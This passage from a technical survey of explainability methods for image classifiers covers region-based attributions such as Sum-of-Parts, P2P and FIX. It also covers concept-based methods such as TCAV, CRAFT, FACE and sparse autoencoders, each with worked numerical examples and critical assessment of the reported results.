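When a photograph of a person and a car is divided into five clusters, the person and the wheels fall in the same one. Boubekki and colleagues find this reassuring, because the network was trained on a dataset with no class for people and little in that training would lead it to represent a person separately. SLIC and another edge-following algorithm outlined parts of the person, which might lead a viewer to expect that the model distinguishes those parts too.

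However, using ten clusters or including earlier layers did give the person a separate region. The borders also vary between runs because k-means starts from random choices. More fundamentally, the network can represent two places with similar activations even though they affect the logit differently.

Averaging saliency maps over these regions often outlines objects better. On photographs of birds, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) overlapped the correct box by at least 70 percent in 9.9 percent of cases. Averaging over the new regions raised this to 31.0 percent for a ResNet-18, compared with 11.0 percent for SLIC superpixels. But averaging over the new regions lowered the figure for LRP on VGG16 from 44.9 to 36.7 percent. These tests also measure plausibility, since the network may not have used the whole bird.

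### Sum-of-Parts

Another option is to build a model that makes its predictions from groups of pixels. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study models whose output is a sum of contributions,

*f*(*x*) = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m, where αᵢ = θᵢ(*x*) × *h*(*x* on group *i*)

Here *h* makes a prediction from one group of pixels alone, and θᵢ(*x*) is that group's weight, which can depend on the whole image.

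They start with the case where every group is a single feature, such as a pixel. If someone removes a set *S* of pixels, the contributions of the affected groups should add up to the change in output of the function that the model has to learn. The deletion error is the difference between the two:

error(*S*) = | change in output when *S* turns black − Σ αᵢ over the groups that overlap *S* |

In *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, removing any one, two or three pixels lowers the output by 1. To match this, the pixel scores in every set would have to add up to 1, which is impossible because if each pixel scores 1, two pixels score 2. If each pixel gets its Shapley value of ⅓, the errors over the seven possible sets add up to 3. If each gets ½, the errors add up to 2, and no other scores give a smaller total. A single group of all three pixels with a contribution of 1 has no error.

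For products of more features, You and colleagues express the search for the best scores as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and prove a lower bound on the total error. They prove a similar bound for insertion, using sums of two overlapping products. They calculate the bounds for up to 20 features and fit exponential curves to them, but exponential growth beyond 20 features is a conjecture.

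The total deletion error grows exponentially, but the number of sets also doubles with each added feature, so the average error per set need not grow. For a product of 20 pixels, scores of 0.1 each give a total error of about 185,000 over more than a million sets. The average is about 0.18, compared with 0.29 for three pixels.

You et al. also conclude that per-feature models cannot represent even simple polynomials. Their bound does not prove this, at least for models that fit their definition. Such a model could give the right output for every image, since its weights can depend on the whole image, but it can't provide pixel scores that correctly predict the effect of every removal.

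If a function is a sum of *m* products of different sets of pixels, *m* groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. For example, *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ needs the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. On an all-white image, where every pixel is 1, each group contributes 1. Removing pixel 2 affects both groups, so the predicted fall is 2, which is correct. An ordinary segmentation cannot produce these groups because it puts each pixel in only one region, and both groups contain pixel 2.

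An exact explanation can need a very large number of groups. The earlier model in which either of two pixels is enough, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂, needs three groups, with a contribution of 1 for each pixel and −1 for the pair. If any one of ten patches is enough, it needs 1,023. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or keep them few enough for a person to read.

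The Sum-of-Parts method learns its groups from class labels alone. For photographs, it works on the patches of a vision transformer:

1. An attention module produces up to 20 sets of patch scores and keeps the top 20 percent of patches in each set. Each selection becomes a group, and groups may overlap.
2. An existing classifier, whose weights stay fixed, makes a prediction from each group with the rest of the image blacked out.
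3. Another attention module gives each group a weight, which is exactly zero for many groups.
4. The final logit is the weighted sum of the groups' logits.

If two groups have logits of 8 and 2 for "beagle" and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they contribute 5.6 and 0.6 to a total of 6.2. The contributions add up exactly because the sum is the last step of the model. A group's contribution may differ from the effect of removing it, since the weights depend on all the groups and may shift when one changes. The contributions also don't explain how the model reaches its prediction from each group.

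On ImageNet photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7 percent. The best of the 14 other methods compared, which used only the patches with the highest SHAP scores, had an error rate of 30.6 percent. The unmodified transformer's error rate was 9.7 percent, so making the model explainable in this way considerably reduces its accuracy. The explanations also apply to the new model rather than to the transformer inside it, and the two often give different answers.

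You et al. tested whether the shapes of the groups revealed the label, as the holes did in the retraining tests. A network trained only on Sum-of-Parts masks did no better than chance, while one trained only on masks from another attribution method reached 13.4 percent accuracy. This supports the view that the evidence is in the visible patches rather than the outline of the selection.

The researchers also used the method on simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two cosmological quantities. Regions with little matter, called voids, contributed an average of 50.7 percent to the estimate of matter density, and dense clusters contributed 34.0 percent. Astronomers already had names for both structures, which made the groups easier to interpret than groups of patches in an ordinary photograph.

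### Choosing superpixels before classifying

In *From Pixels to Perception*, Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) also build a model that uses only part of the image. Their method, P2P, selects whole superpixels instead of single pixels, because an evenly spaced pattern of single pixels can hide most of an image and still leave nearly all the information in it. The table compares the accuracy of a classifier trained on full images, one trained on such patterns, and P2P.

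| Images | Share visible | Full image | Evenly spaced pixels | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| COCO-10 (ten kinds of object) | 40% | 89.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-9 (nine broad classes) | 30% | 94.5 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 71.2 | 70.7 | 68.7 |

A search for the fewest pixels that preserve the prediction could settle on a pattern unrelated to what the image shows. But hiding a whole superpixel removes a part such as a wing or a wheel, which the surrounding regions can't easily replace.

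P2P divides the image into about 100 SLIC superpixels. A selector network gives each one a probability of staying visible. The program draws a mask from these probabilities and passes the masked image to the classifier. Training rewards a high probability for the correct class and penalizes the selector if the expected visible share of the image exceeds a limit τ. The selector also learns which superpixels tend to belong together. To explain a new image, the program raises τ step by step until the classifier gives some class a probability of at least 0.8 on ImageNet or 0.99 on the other datasets.

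On COCO-10, 47 percent of the visible area lay on the labelled object, compared with 25 percent for a random selection and 36 percent for the next best method, COMET. COMET dims pixels instead of hiding them. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks, so that the least important areas were brightest, accuracy fell only from 88.4 to 88.0 percent. The classifier was evidently still using the dimmed areas, much as Sakowicz found with evenly darkened photographs.

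P2P's classifier doesn't receive hidden regions directly, but the selector processes the whole image and trains together with the classifier, so its choice of regions could in principle encode the answer. REAL-X, an earlier method, trains the classifier on random masks to prevent this, but its accuracy was lower than P2P's on three of the four datasets. As with SEAMS, the visible regions are sufficient but may not all be necessary.

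### Comparing regions with expert knowledge

The right grouping might also be the one that specialists already use. Jin and colleagues built the FIX benchmark to measure how close a set of proposed groups comes to such expert features, including organs in surgical images and anatomical structures in chest X-rays. For a proposed group *g*, the alignment is its best overlap with any expert region *g*\*:

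alignment(*g*) = max over *g*\* of |*g* ∩ *g*\*| / |*g* ∪ *g*\*|

Each pixel then gets the average alignment of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the FIXScore is the average over all pixels. Suppose an image has ten pixels and experts divide it into pixels 1 to 4 and pixels 5 to 10. A program proposes the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. Their alignments are 1 and 3/6, and pixels 8 to 10 are in no group, so the FIXScore is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0)/10 = 0.55.

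| Groups | Surgical images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Random groups | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Watershed | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Segment Anything (a large segmentation model) | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. Their results on surgical images also show a weakness in the measure. Treating the whole image as one group scored higher than every segmentation, because that group's alignment is the share of the image that the largest expert region covers. On maps of matter in the universe, where the alignment uses a different formula, random groups scored about as well as nearly everything else.

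FIX does not test whether a classifier uses the expert regions. A group that matches the gallbladder perfectly will be easy for a surgeon to discuss, but the classifier may have responded to a reflection on a nearby instrument.

### Region scores across a dataset

Nobody can look through thousands of saliency maps, so Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarize them in what they call Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation model finds named regions in each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". For each region, the program averages the scores of its pixels:

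region score = | (sum of the pixel scores in the region) / (number of pixels in the region) |

It then averages these values over all images in which that name appears. This can group occurrences of a watermark even when they are in different corners, unlike a method that groups maps by where they are bright.

Hinns and Martens tested the tables by training networks to tell horses from zebras and adding watermarks to some of the zebra pictures. The tables already showed a strong influence of the watermark when 15 percent of the zebra pictures had one. Even at 25 percent, adding watermarks to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, although the watermark ranked about 2.3 on average among the 12 regions.

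The gradual rise across networks is good evidence because the images and regions stayed the same while the training data changed. A single table would be harder to interpret, since saliency maps can highlight a visible tag that the model hardly uses, as Adebayo and colleagues found with X-rays. The researchers also had to put "watermark" on the list of names, so someone who didn't suspect a watermark would not have had a row for it.

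Averaging scores within each region favours small, intense regions over large, faint ones. In one of the tables, the watermark scored 0.0135 per pixel and the mane 0.0051. If the watermark covered 400 pixels and the mane 4,000, their totals would be 5.4 and 20.4, and the mane would rank first. For methods that satisfy completeness, the totals show how the output divides among the regions, while the averages show where the score is most concentrated.

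The ranking also depends on how the table treats missing regions. One version gives a region a score of zero in every image where the segmentation model fails to find it, so a rare but influential feature ranks low. Hinns and Martens therefore also report averages over only the images that contain the region. They acknowledge that wrong names, missed objects and regions of the wrong size can make the tables less useful.

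### Regions that people see and regions that models use

A region that is obvious to a person may not be a unit for the model. Boubekki and colleagues searched for an order of hiding regions that would keep a network's output high for as long as possible. In one photograph of a bird, the program hid the bird first, and the network still recognised it, apparently from the bird-shaped hole. The evidence was in the outline, which belongs as much to the background as to the bird, so no segmentation into "bird" and "background" could assign it correctly.

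The regrouping example suggests a way to check a segmentation against the model. If hiding two regions together changes the output by the sum of their separate effects, there is no evidence that the border between them separates pixels that interact. Archipelago tests pairs of features in a similar way, but You et al. point out that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of features. A vision transformer with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. Whether two parts interact can also depend on what else is visible. For example, if the model's output is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, pixels 1 and 2 interact only if pixel 3 isn't black.

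People can also draw the regions themselves and experiment with them. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built *LIMEcraft* for this because automatic superpixels often fail when objects overlap, the image is noisy, or a pattern such as zebra stripes breaks up an object. The user outlines an area, and the program divides the inside and the outside into smaller regions separately, so no region crosses the outline.

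Hryniewska and colleagues outlined a mole in a photograph that a network had classified as a harmless mole with a probability of 55 percent. Changing the mole's colour changed the prediction to a different harmless growth, with a probability of 99.8 percent. Enlarging the mole made melanoma the most likely class, and so did digitally removing the hairs. The network was not very accurate, and these are edits to a single image, but they show that the prediction depended on the mole's colour and size, which a score for the mole region could not have separated. It also depended on thin hairs, which a superpixel would probably merge with the skin around them.

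## Explaining predictions by concepts

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the map for "zebra" is bright on the animal's flank, the model may have responded to the stripes, the black and white colouring or the curve of the body, which all occupy the same pixels. Scoring smaller regions would not separate them. Concept-based methods instead use the network's activations to try to identify which properties mattered.

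*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the usual first step, which is to cut the network in two at a chosen layer:

*f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*))

The first part of the model, *g*, turns the image into activations, and the second part, *h*, turns the activations into the output. The activations for one image, or for one position in it, are a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "striped", represented by a single unit or a direction in this space. In a layer with two units, the direction (0.8, 0.6) would represent "striped" if making an image more striped raised the two activations in that proportion.

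The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. According to *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025), its main support is that a linear classifier trained on a network's upper layers can often recognise concepts. This shows that the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

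### Concepts defined by example images

TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") lets a user choose a concept after training and define it with example images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", it works as follows:

1. The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
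3. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each zebra photograph, it computes the gradient of the "zebra" logit with respect to the activations *a* and multiplies it by *v*:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

If *S* is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. The table gives invented gradients for four photographs, with *v* = (0.8, 0.6).

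| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if every gradient were a hundred times smaller, because the score depends only on the sign of each value. In the last layer of a network such as ResNet-50, the logit is a linear function of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and the score can only be 0 or 1.

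Like a plain gradient, *S* measures the effect of adding slightly more of the concept, not how much the stripes already in the photograph contributed. Saturation can bring *S* close to zero.

However, TCAV can test for effects that no saliency map can show. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affects a prediction of "doctor". Such a concept may be spread across the whole image, so there may be no region that contains only that concept.

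### What the examples bring with them

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of images, which may be more than the user intended. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, compute the vector without a classifier, by subtracting averages:

*v* = (average activations for the concept) − (average activations for other concepts)

Suppose the first unit responds to stripes and the second to grass. If the striped examples average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1), then *v* = (2, 0). If the user happened to choose striped animals standing on grass, their average might be (3, 2), which gives *v* = (2, 1). Suppose also that the logit for the class "lawn" depends only on the second unit, with gradient (0, 1). The first vector then gives *S* = 0 and the second gives *S* = 1. With the second set of examples, stripes seem to count as evidence for "lawn".

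Elisha and colleagues cite earlier work that found averages less sensitive than a classifier to outliers and to the choice of examples. But averaging does not remove the grass, because it appears in every example. They therefore cut the concept out of each image and compute the vector from those segments. When they used whole images instead, their method's insertion area on ImageNet fell from 59.2 to 57.0 percent. Cutting out segments can't separate properties that share the same pixels, though. If every striped segment is also black and white, the vector will mix the pattern with the colours.

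### One direction to detect a concept and another to change it

A linear classifier can also find the wrong direction for a concept even when the examples are well chosen, for the same reason that a suppressor variable gets a high score. Suppose one unit's activation is *a*₁ = *s* + *d*, where *s* is the stripes and *d* is the lighting, and another's is *a*₂ = *d*. As in the earlier example with two pixels, the classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the lighting, so its direction is (1, −1). But if only the stripes in an image change, only *a*₁ changes, so the activations move along (1, 0).

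Suppose a class has the logit −*a*₂, which depends only on the lighting. Its gradient is (0, −1). The dot product of this gradient with the classifier's direction (1, −1) is *S* = 1, so TCAV would count stripes as raising the logit. The dot product with (1, 0) is 0, which is correct.

Doumanoglou and colleagues call (1, −1) the decoding direction, which shows where a concept is present, and (1, 0) the encoding direction, which shows how the output responds when the concept changes. They estimate the encoding direction with the covariance "pattern" described earlier for suppressors, which gives (1, 0) here if stripes and lighting are unrelated. Their method learns both directions without labelled examples, and a separate step names each detector by comparing it with annotated images. To measure a concept's influence, they use an existing test that moves the activations along the encoding direction,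 records how the probability of a class changes, and compares this change with the effect of random directions.

They also combine the two directions into a map. Suppose one unit of a concept raises a class's logit by 2, and the decoding direction detects 0.5 units of the concept at one position and none at another. The map's value is then 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. The decoding direction alone would highlight every place where the concept appears, whether or not the concept affects the class.

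### Concepts found by factorization

Collecting examples by hand takes work, and users can only test concepts they think of. ACE, a method from 2019, was an early attempt to find concepts automatically. As Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) explain in *FACE*, ACE divides images of one class into superpixels, groups the superpixels by their activations, and treats each group as a concept. TCAV then scores the groups. A group can mix several properties, and ACE has to assign each superpixel to one group even if the superpixel contains both fur and grass.

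A later method, ICE, replaced the grouping with non-negative matrix factorization, and Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed this further in *CRAFT*. Their program cuts images of one class into crops and writes the crops' activations as the rows of a table *A*. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to *A*:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept, represented as a pattern of activations. Each row of *U* gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Suppose the concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), and a crop contains 0.5 of the first and 1 of the second. Its activations are then (1, 1.5, 3). The program has to find both the concepts and the amounts from the activations alone. No entry of *U* or *W* may be negative, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel. The original activations must also be non-negative, as they are in ReLU networks.

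To score a concept, CRAFT varies the amounts at random, runs the second part of the network, and measures the share of the output's variance that comes from each concept, called its Sobol index. If the output is 3*u*₁ + *u*₂ and the two amounts vary independently with equal variance, the first concept accounts for 90 percent of the output's variance and the second for 10 percent. The indices are the same for 3*u*₁ − *u*₂, so they do not show whether a concept counts for or against the class. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can factorize again at an earlier layer to split it into simpler concepts.

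In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". They named the two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. This explains the mistake better than a heatmap does, but it depends on a person looking at the crops and naming the concepts. The second concept might equally be "thick pale fabric". Editing the suit in the photograph would help to decide between the two descriptions.

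### From a concept back to the pixels

To show where a concept appears in a particular photograph, CRAFT makes another saliency map, which explains the amount of the concept instead of the logit. It can use any attribution method for this. CRAFT computes the amounts by optimization rather than with a simple formula, so it needs a technique called implicit differentiation to work out how each pixel affects them.

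Concept relevance propagation, a method from 2023, uses layer-wise relevance propagation and treats single units as concepts. It runs the usual backward pass to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one unit, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels. Suppose the rules preserve total relevance, and a logit of 5 divides into 4 for one unit and 1 for another. The pixel values then sum to 4 in the first unit's map and 1 in the second's. Adding the two maps gives the ordinary map, so the method separates evidence that a single map would combine.

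This produces too many maps to look at. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, count about 8,000 for one image in a ResNet-34. They rank the maps by total relevance and factorize the highest-ranked ones into 10. In 300 photographs of five bird species, they marked the features experts use to tell the species apart. The 10 maps matched these features only slightly less well than the full set did. This test measures how plausible the maps are to an expert, but the network may distinguish the birds differently. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, so even an accurate map of its relevance may have no single meaning.

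Elisha and colleagues combine a concept's location with its relevance to the prediction. GPT-4o, a language model, proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model looks for them in images. The program keeps attributes that it finds in at least 15 percent of the class's images and that overlap sufficiently with the object, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It computes a vector for each from 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show others. For a new image, the score of concept *k* at one position is

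(presence of *k*, from 0 to 1) × (relevance of that position to the class)

The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, with extra weight for feature maps associated with the concept. If the presence is 0.8 and the relevance is 0.5, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The program also blanks out the concept and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the relative drop is one third, and the concept adds 0.4 × ⅓ ≈ 0.13 to the final map at that position.

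On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, ConEx had an insertion area of 59.1 percent, compared with 58.0 for the best pixel method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion area was 8.5, compared with 9.5 and 12.7. The advantage over the best pixel method is small, and ConEx computes its weights in a way that closely resembles the deletion test. ConEx also did best on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with interchangeable parts, where researchers can measure each part's effect on the output. But in that test ConEx received the bird's actual parts as its concepts, which suits a test that scores parts.

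The larger problem is that the list of candidate concepts may omit what the model relies on. If the model relies on a watermark, a faithful map has to include it. Elisha and colleagues instead argue that their maps are good at excluding spurious correlations. GPT-4o is unlikely to propose a watermark as an attribute of a horse, and the overlap requirement favours concepts on the object. On ImageNet, the concepts that passed covered only 37 percent of the object on average. A user looking for an unknown shortcut could get a convincing map that shows only ears and tails and misses the shortcut.

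A difference of averages also has a problem as a detector. If lighting is the same on average in both sets of segments, this difference is the encoding direction, which is (1, 0) in the earlier example. That direction suits a test of how the output responds to stripes, but as a detector it gives *s* + *d*, so it would give 3 for an image with no stripes and a disturbance of 3.

These concept maps can have the same limitations as other saliency maps. CRAFT and ConEx can both produce maps as coarse as Grad-CAM's, and integrated gradients for the amount of "striped" still depend on the baseline. The tokens of a vision transformer mix information from the whole image, so Elisha and colleagues make localized maps only for convolutional networks and use transformer concepts to describe whole classes.

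### Factorizations that change the prediction

A factorization can reproduce the activations closely but lose the part that determined the prediction. Suppose an image has activations (10, 0.5) and the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit is 8*a*₂ − 0.2*a*₁. The difference is 4 − 2 = 2, so the model predicts "cat". A reconstruction of (10, 0) omits only 0.25% of the squared activation, but it changes the difference to −2 and the prediction to "dog". An explanation based on this reconstruction would explain a prediction the model did not make.

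Bhusal and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100 to 40 percent. Their own method, FACE, adds agreement with the original prediction to what the factorization minimizes:

½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ × KL(*h*(*A*) ‖ *h*(*UW*ᵀ))

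KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. λ sets how much weight agreement gets. If the divergence is ε, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, summed over all classes, are at most √(2ε). A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that these differences are small.

The table compares CRAFT and FACE with 25 concepts per class. Concept deletion removes the concepts in order of importance and measures the area above the accuracy curve, so a higher score is better.

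| Images and network | Divergence, CRAFT | Divergence, FACE | Concept deletion, CRAFT | Concept deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| Faces, ResNet-34 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
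| Faces, MobileNetV2 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE is better in every row, but a larger improvement in divergence doesn't always come with a larger improvement in the deletion result. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the deletion result improved considerably although the divergence hardly changed. On the faces, the divergence fell by more than 80 percent, but the deletion result improved only a little. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that with only four classes, removing a few concepts may not be enough to disrupt a prediction. Better agreement with the predictions may therefore not fully explain the better deletion results. A divergence of 0.22 is also not small, since the bound allows the differences to add up to 0.66 out of a possible 2.

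The methods also led to different explanations. For faces labelled "gray hair", the top concept was hair in CRAFT, the forehead in ICE and facial features in FACE. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. That goes further than the evidence, because different concepts can reproduce the same activations exactly. Suppose one unit responds to ears and another to fur, and a crop has the activations (2, 1). The crop could contain 2 of "ears", (1, 0), and 1 of "fur", (0, 1), or it could contain 1 of "ears" and 1 of "furry ears", (1, 1). If every crop has at least as much of the first activation as of the second, both pairs of concepts fit all the data and give the same predictions. Requiring agreement with the model rules out bad reconstructions but does not show which of these two explanations is right.

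### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT and FACE look for a separate set of concepts in each class, so they can find the same concept twice without connecting the two. A sparse autoencoder learns one large dictionary of directions for all images. It consists of an encoder, which computes how much of each dictionary item an activation vector *a* contains, and a decoder, which adds the items back together:

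*z* = σ(*W*_enc(*a* − *b*)), *â* = *W*_dec*z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of amounts, *â* is the reconstruction, *b* is a constant, and σ sets most of the amounts to zero. A common choice of σ keeps only the *K* largest amounts. Training makes *â* as close to *a* as possible under this limit.

The dictionary usually has more items than the layer has units, so that properties which share units can each have their own item. Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 of the first item plus 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third alone. The sparsity limit favours the third because it uses one item instead of two, but that item may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

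In a vision transformer, the sparse autoencoder can run on every patch, which gives each dictionary item a grid of activation values. Enlarged to the size of the image, this grid is a saliency map of where the item is active, but it doesn't show whether the item affected a prediction. Much work on sparse autoencoders for images uses DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, or CLIP, which matches images to captions. These models produce general-purpose representations of images, and a classifier can be added to them.

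One dictionary can also serve several models. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trained one with 8,192 items on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders. The method adds up the three models' values for each item, and every model may use only the *K* items with the highest totals. On the paper's measure, agreement between the models' concepts reached 0.80, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method. The maps for items such as "bus" also highlight similar parts of an image across models.

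The selection rule may account for part of this agreement. If an item has a value of 5 in one model and 0.5 in another, the total of 5.5 can be high enough to make it available in both, even though its value in the second model alone might have been too low. A shared item is therefore weaker evidence that two models represent the same concept than an item that appears in two separately trained dictionaries.

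### Dictionary items and human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether dictionary items correspond to properties that people have labelled, such as "striped belly" in photographs of birds. They counted each item as active or inactive in each image and compared this with the labels. Their measure, F1, combines two shares: how many of the images in which the item is active have the property, and how many of the images with the property activate the item.

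Several items may each detect the same property in different images, so the program can combine up to three items. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly, item A is active in images 1 and 2, and item B is active in images 3, 4 and 5. F1 is 0.67 for A and 0.57 for B. If activity in either item counts as a detection, the pair finds all four striped-belly images with one false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.89. Combinations consistently did better than single items.

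An item could still match "striped belly" because birds with striped bellies often sit on a particular kind of branch. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They checked the edits with a classifier and by eye. Their TAPAScore measures whether the matched items respond:

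TAPAScore = (change in items for the added property) − (change in items for the removed property)

If the items for "spotted" become active in 60 percent of the pairs, and the items for "plain" become inactive in 50 percent, the result is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The highest possible value is 2.

As with saliency maps, a randomization test showed problems with some existing measures. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. A common measure of whether each item has a single meaning hardly changed on either dataset. A measure of how well the items preserve similarities between images was higher for the untrained autoencoder. F1 fell clearly, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

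The best dictionary size depended on which of the two new measures was used. Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096. On bird photographs, autoencoders that keep the *K* largest amounts matched the labels best with 2,048 items, but their TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries offer more items that match a label without responding when the property itself changes. The pattern varied between types of autoencoder, and one did best with 2,048 items on photographs of everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes overall. All the autoencoders matched the bird labels much less well than linear classifiers trained directly on them, so information present in the activations did not become separate items.

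These tests measure agreement with human labels. They would fail an item for a texture that has no name even if a classifier depended on that texture, and they could pass an item for "striped belly" even if no classifier used it. This fits Klotz and colleagues' definition of interpretability as agreement with human concepts, but a high score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to a prediction.

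### One concept in several pieces

Maps from sparse autoencoders often have holes. A feature for grass may be active in some patches of a lawn but not in those between them, where another feature is active instead. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) traces this to the training objective, which sums a separate loss for each patch. Rearranging an image's patches, together with their activations, leaves the total loss unchanged, so the objective does not favor a feature that covers a whole region.

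Suppose six patches in a row show grass. One item could be active in all of them, or two items could alternate:

| | Item A | Item B | Sum of amounts | Squared differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Two items | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 6 | 10 |

If both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, training an ordinary autoencoder does not favour the first. Mencattini and colleagues' version, Spatial-SAE, adds a penalty for differences between neighbours. To avoid smoothing away small objects and edges, it splits the amounts into a smooth part, to which this penalty applies, and a local part, which may vary sharply.

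On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than ordinary autoencoders in 96 percent of comparisons. On DINOv2 activations from photographs of scenes, the researchers compared the best item for each labelled class of object with a linear classifier for that class. Among autoencoders that keep only the *K* largest amounts, the item's F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent of the classifier's. A measure of whether patches in the same region use similar items rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

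The reconstruction was less accurate than that of ordinary autoencoders, which reproduced a larger share of the variation, by 0.11 for slow changes across the image and by 0.37 for fine detail. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they think concepts mostly extend over regions. That is reasonable for grass and ceilings, but a classifier may rely on the fine detail, and they did not test how the less accurate reconstruction affects predictions.

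Smoother maps tend to match labelled regions better whatever the model does, much as blurring improved results in removal tests. The artificial data is better evidence because the right concepts are known, although it also has smooth regions by design. Spatial-SAE computes the smooth part for each patch only from its neighbours. This makes the map easier to read as a region, but a bright patch in the map for "grass" may mean only that there is grass around it.

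### A model that computes with its concepts

The methods so far approximate an existing model. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximation by building the sparse autoencoder into the classifier. The later layers receive only the reconstructed activations, so any information that affects the logit has to pass through the concepts.

The classifier also uses a special kind of layer, called B-cos, which has no constant terms. In the simplest version, a unit with weights *w* of length 1 outputs

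(*w* · *x*) × |cos(*x*, *w*)|

where the cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (4, 3), the weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. The first input contributes 0.96 × 0.6 × 4 = 2.304, and the second contributes the same amount. Every layer can divide its output in this way, so the logit equals the sum of the concepts' contributions, and the amount of each concept equals the sum of its pixels' contributions. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3 percent of the "school bus" logit.

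As with other scores that satisfy completeness, a contribution need not equal the effect of removal. If the second input above is set to 0, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output to 1.44. The output drops by 3.168, although the second input contributed only 2.304.

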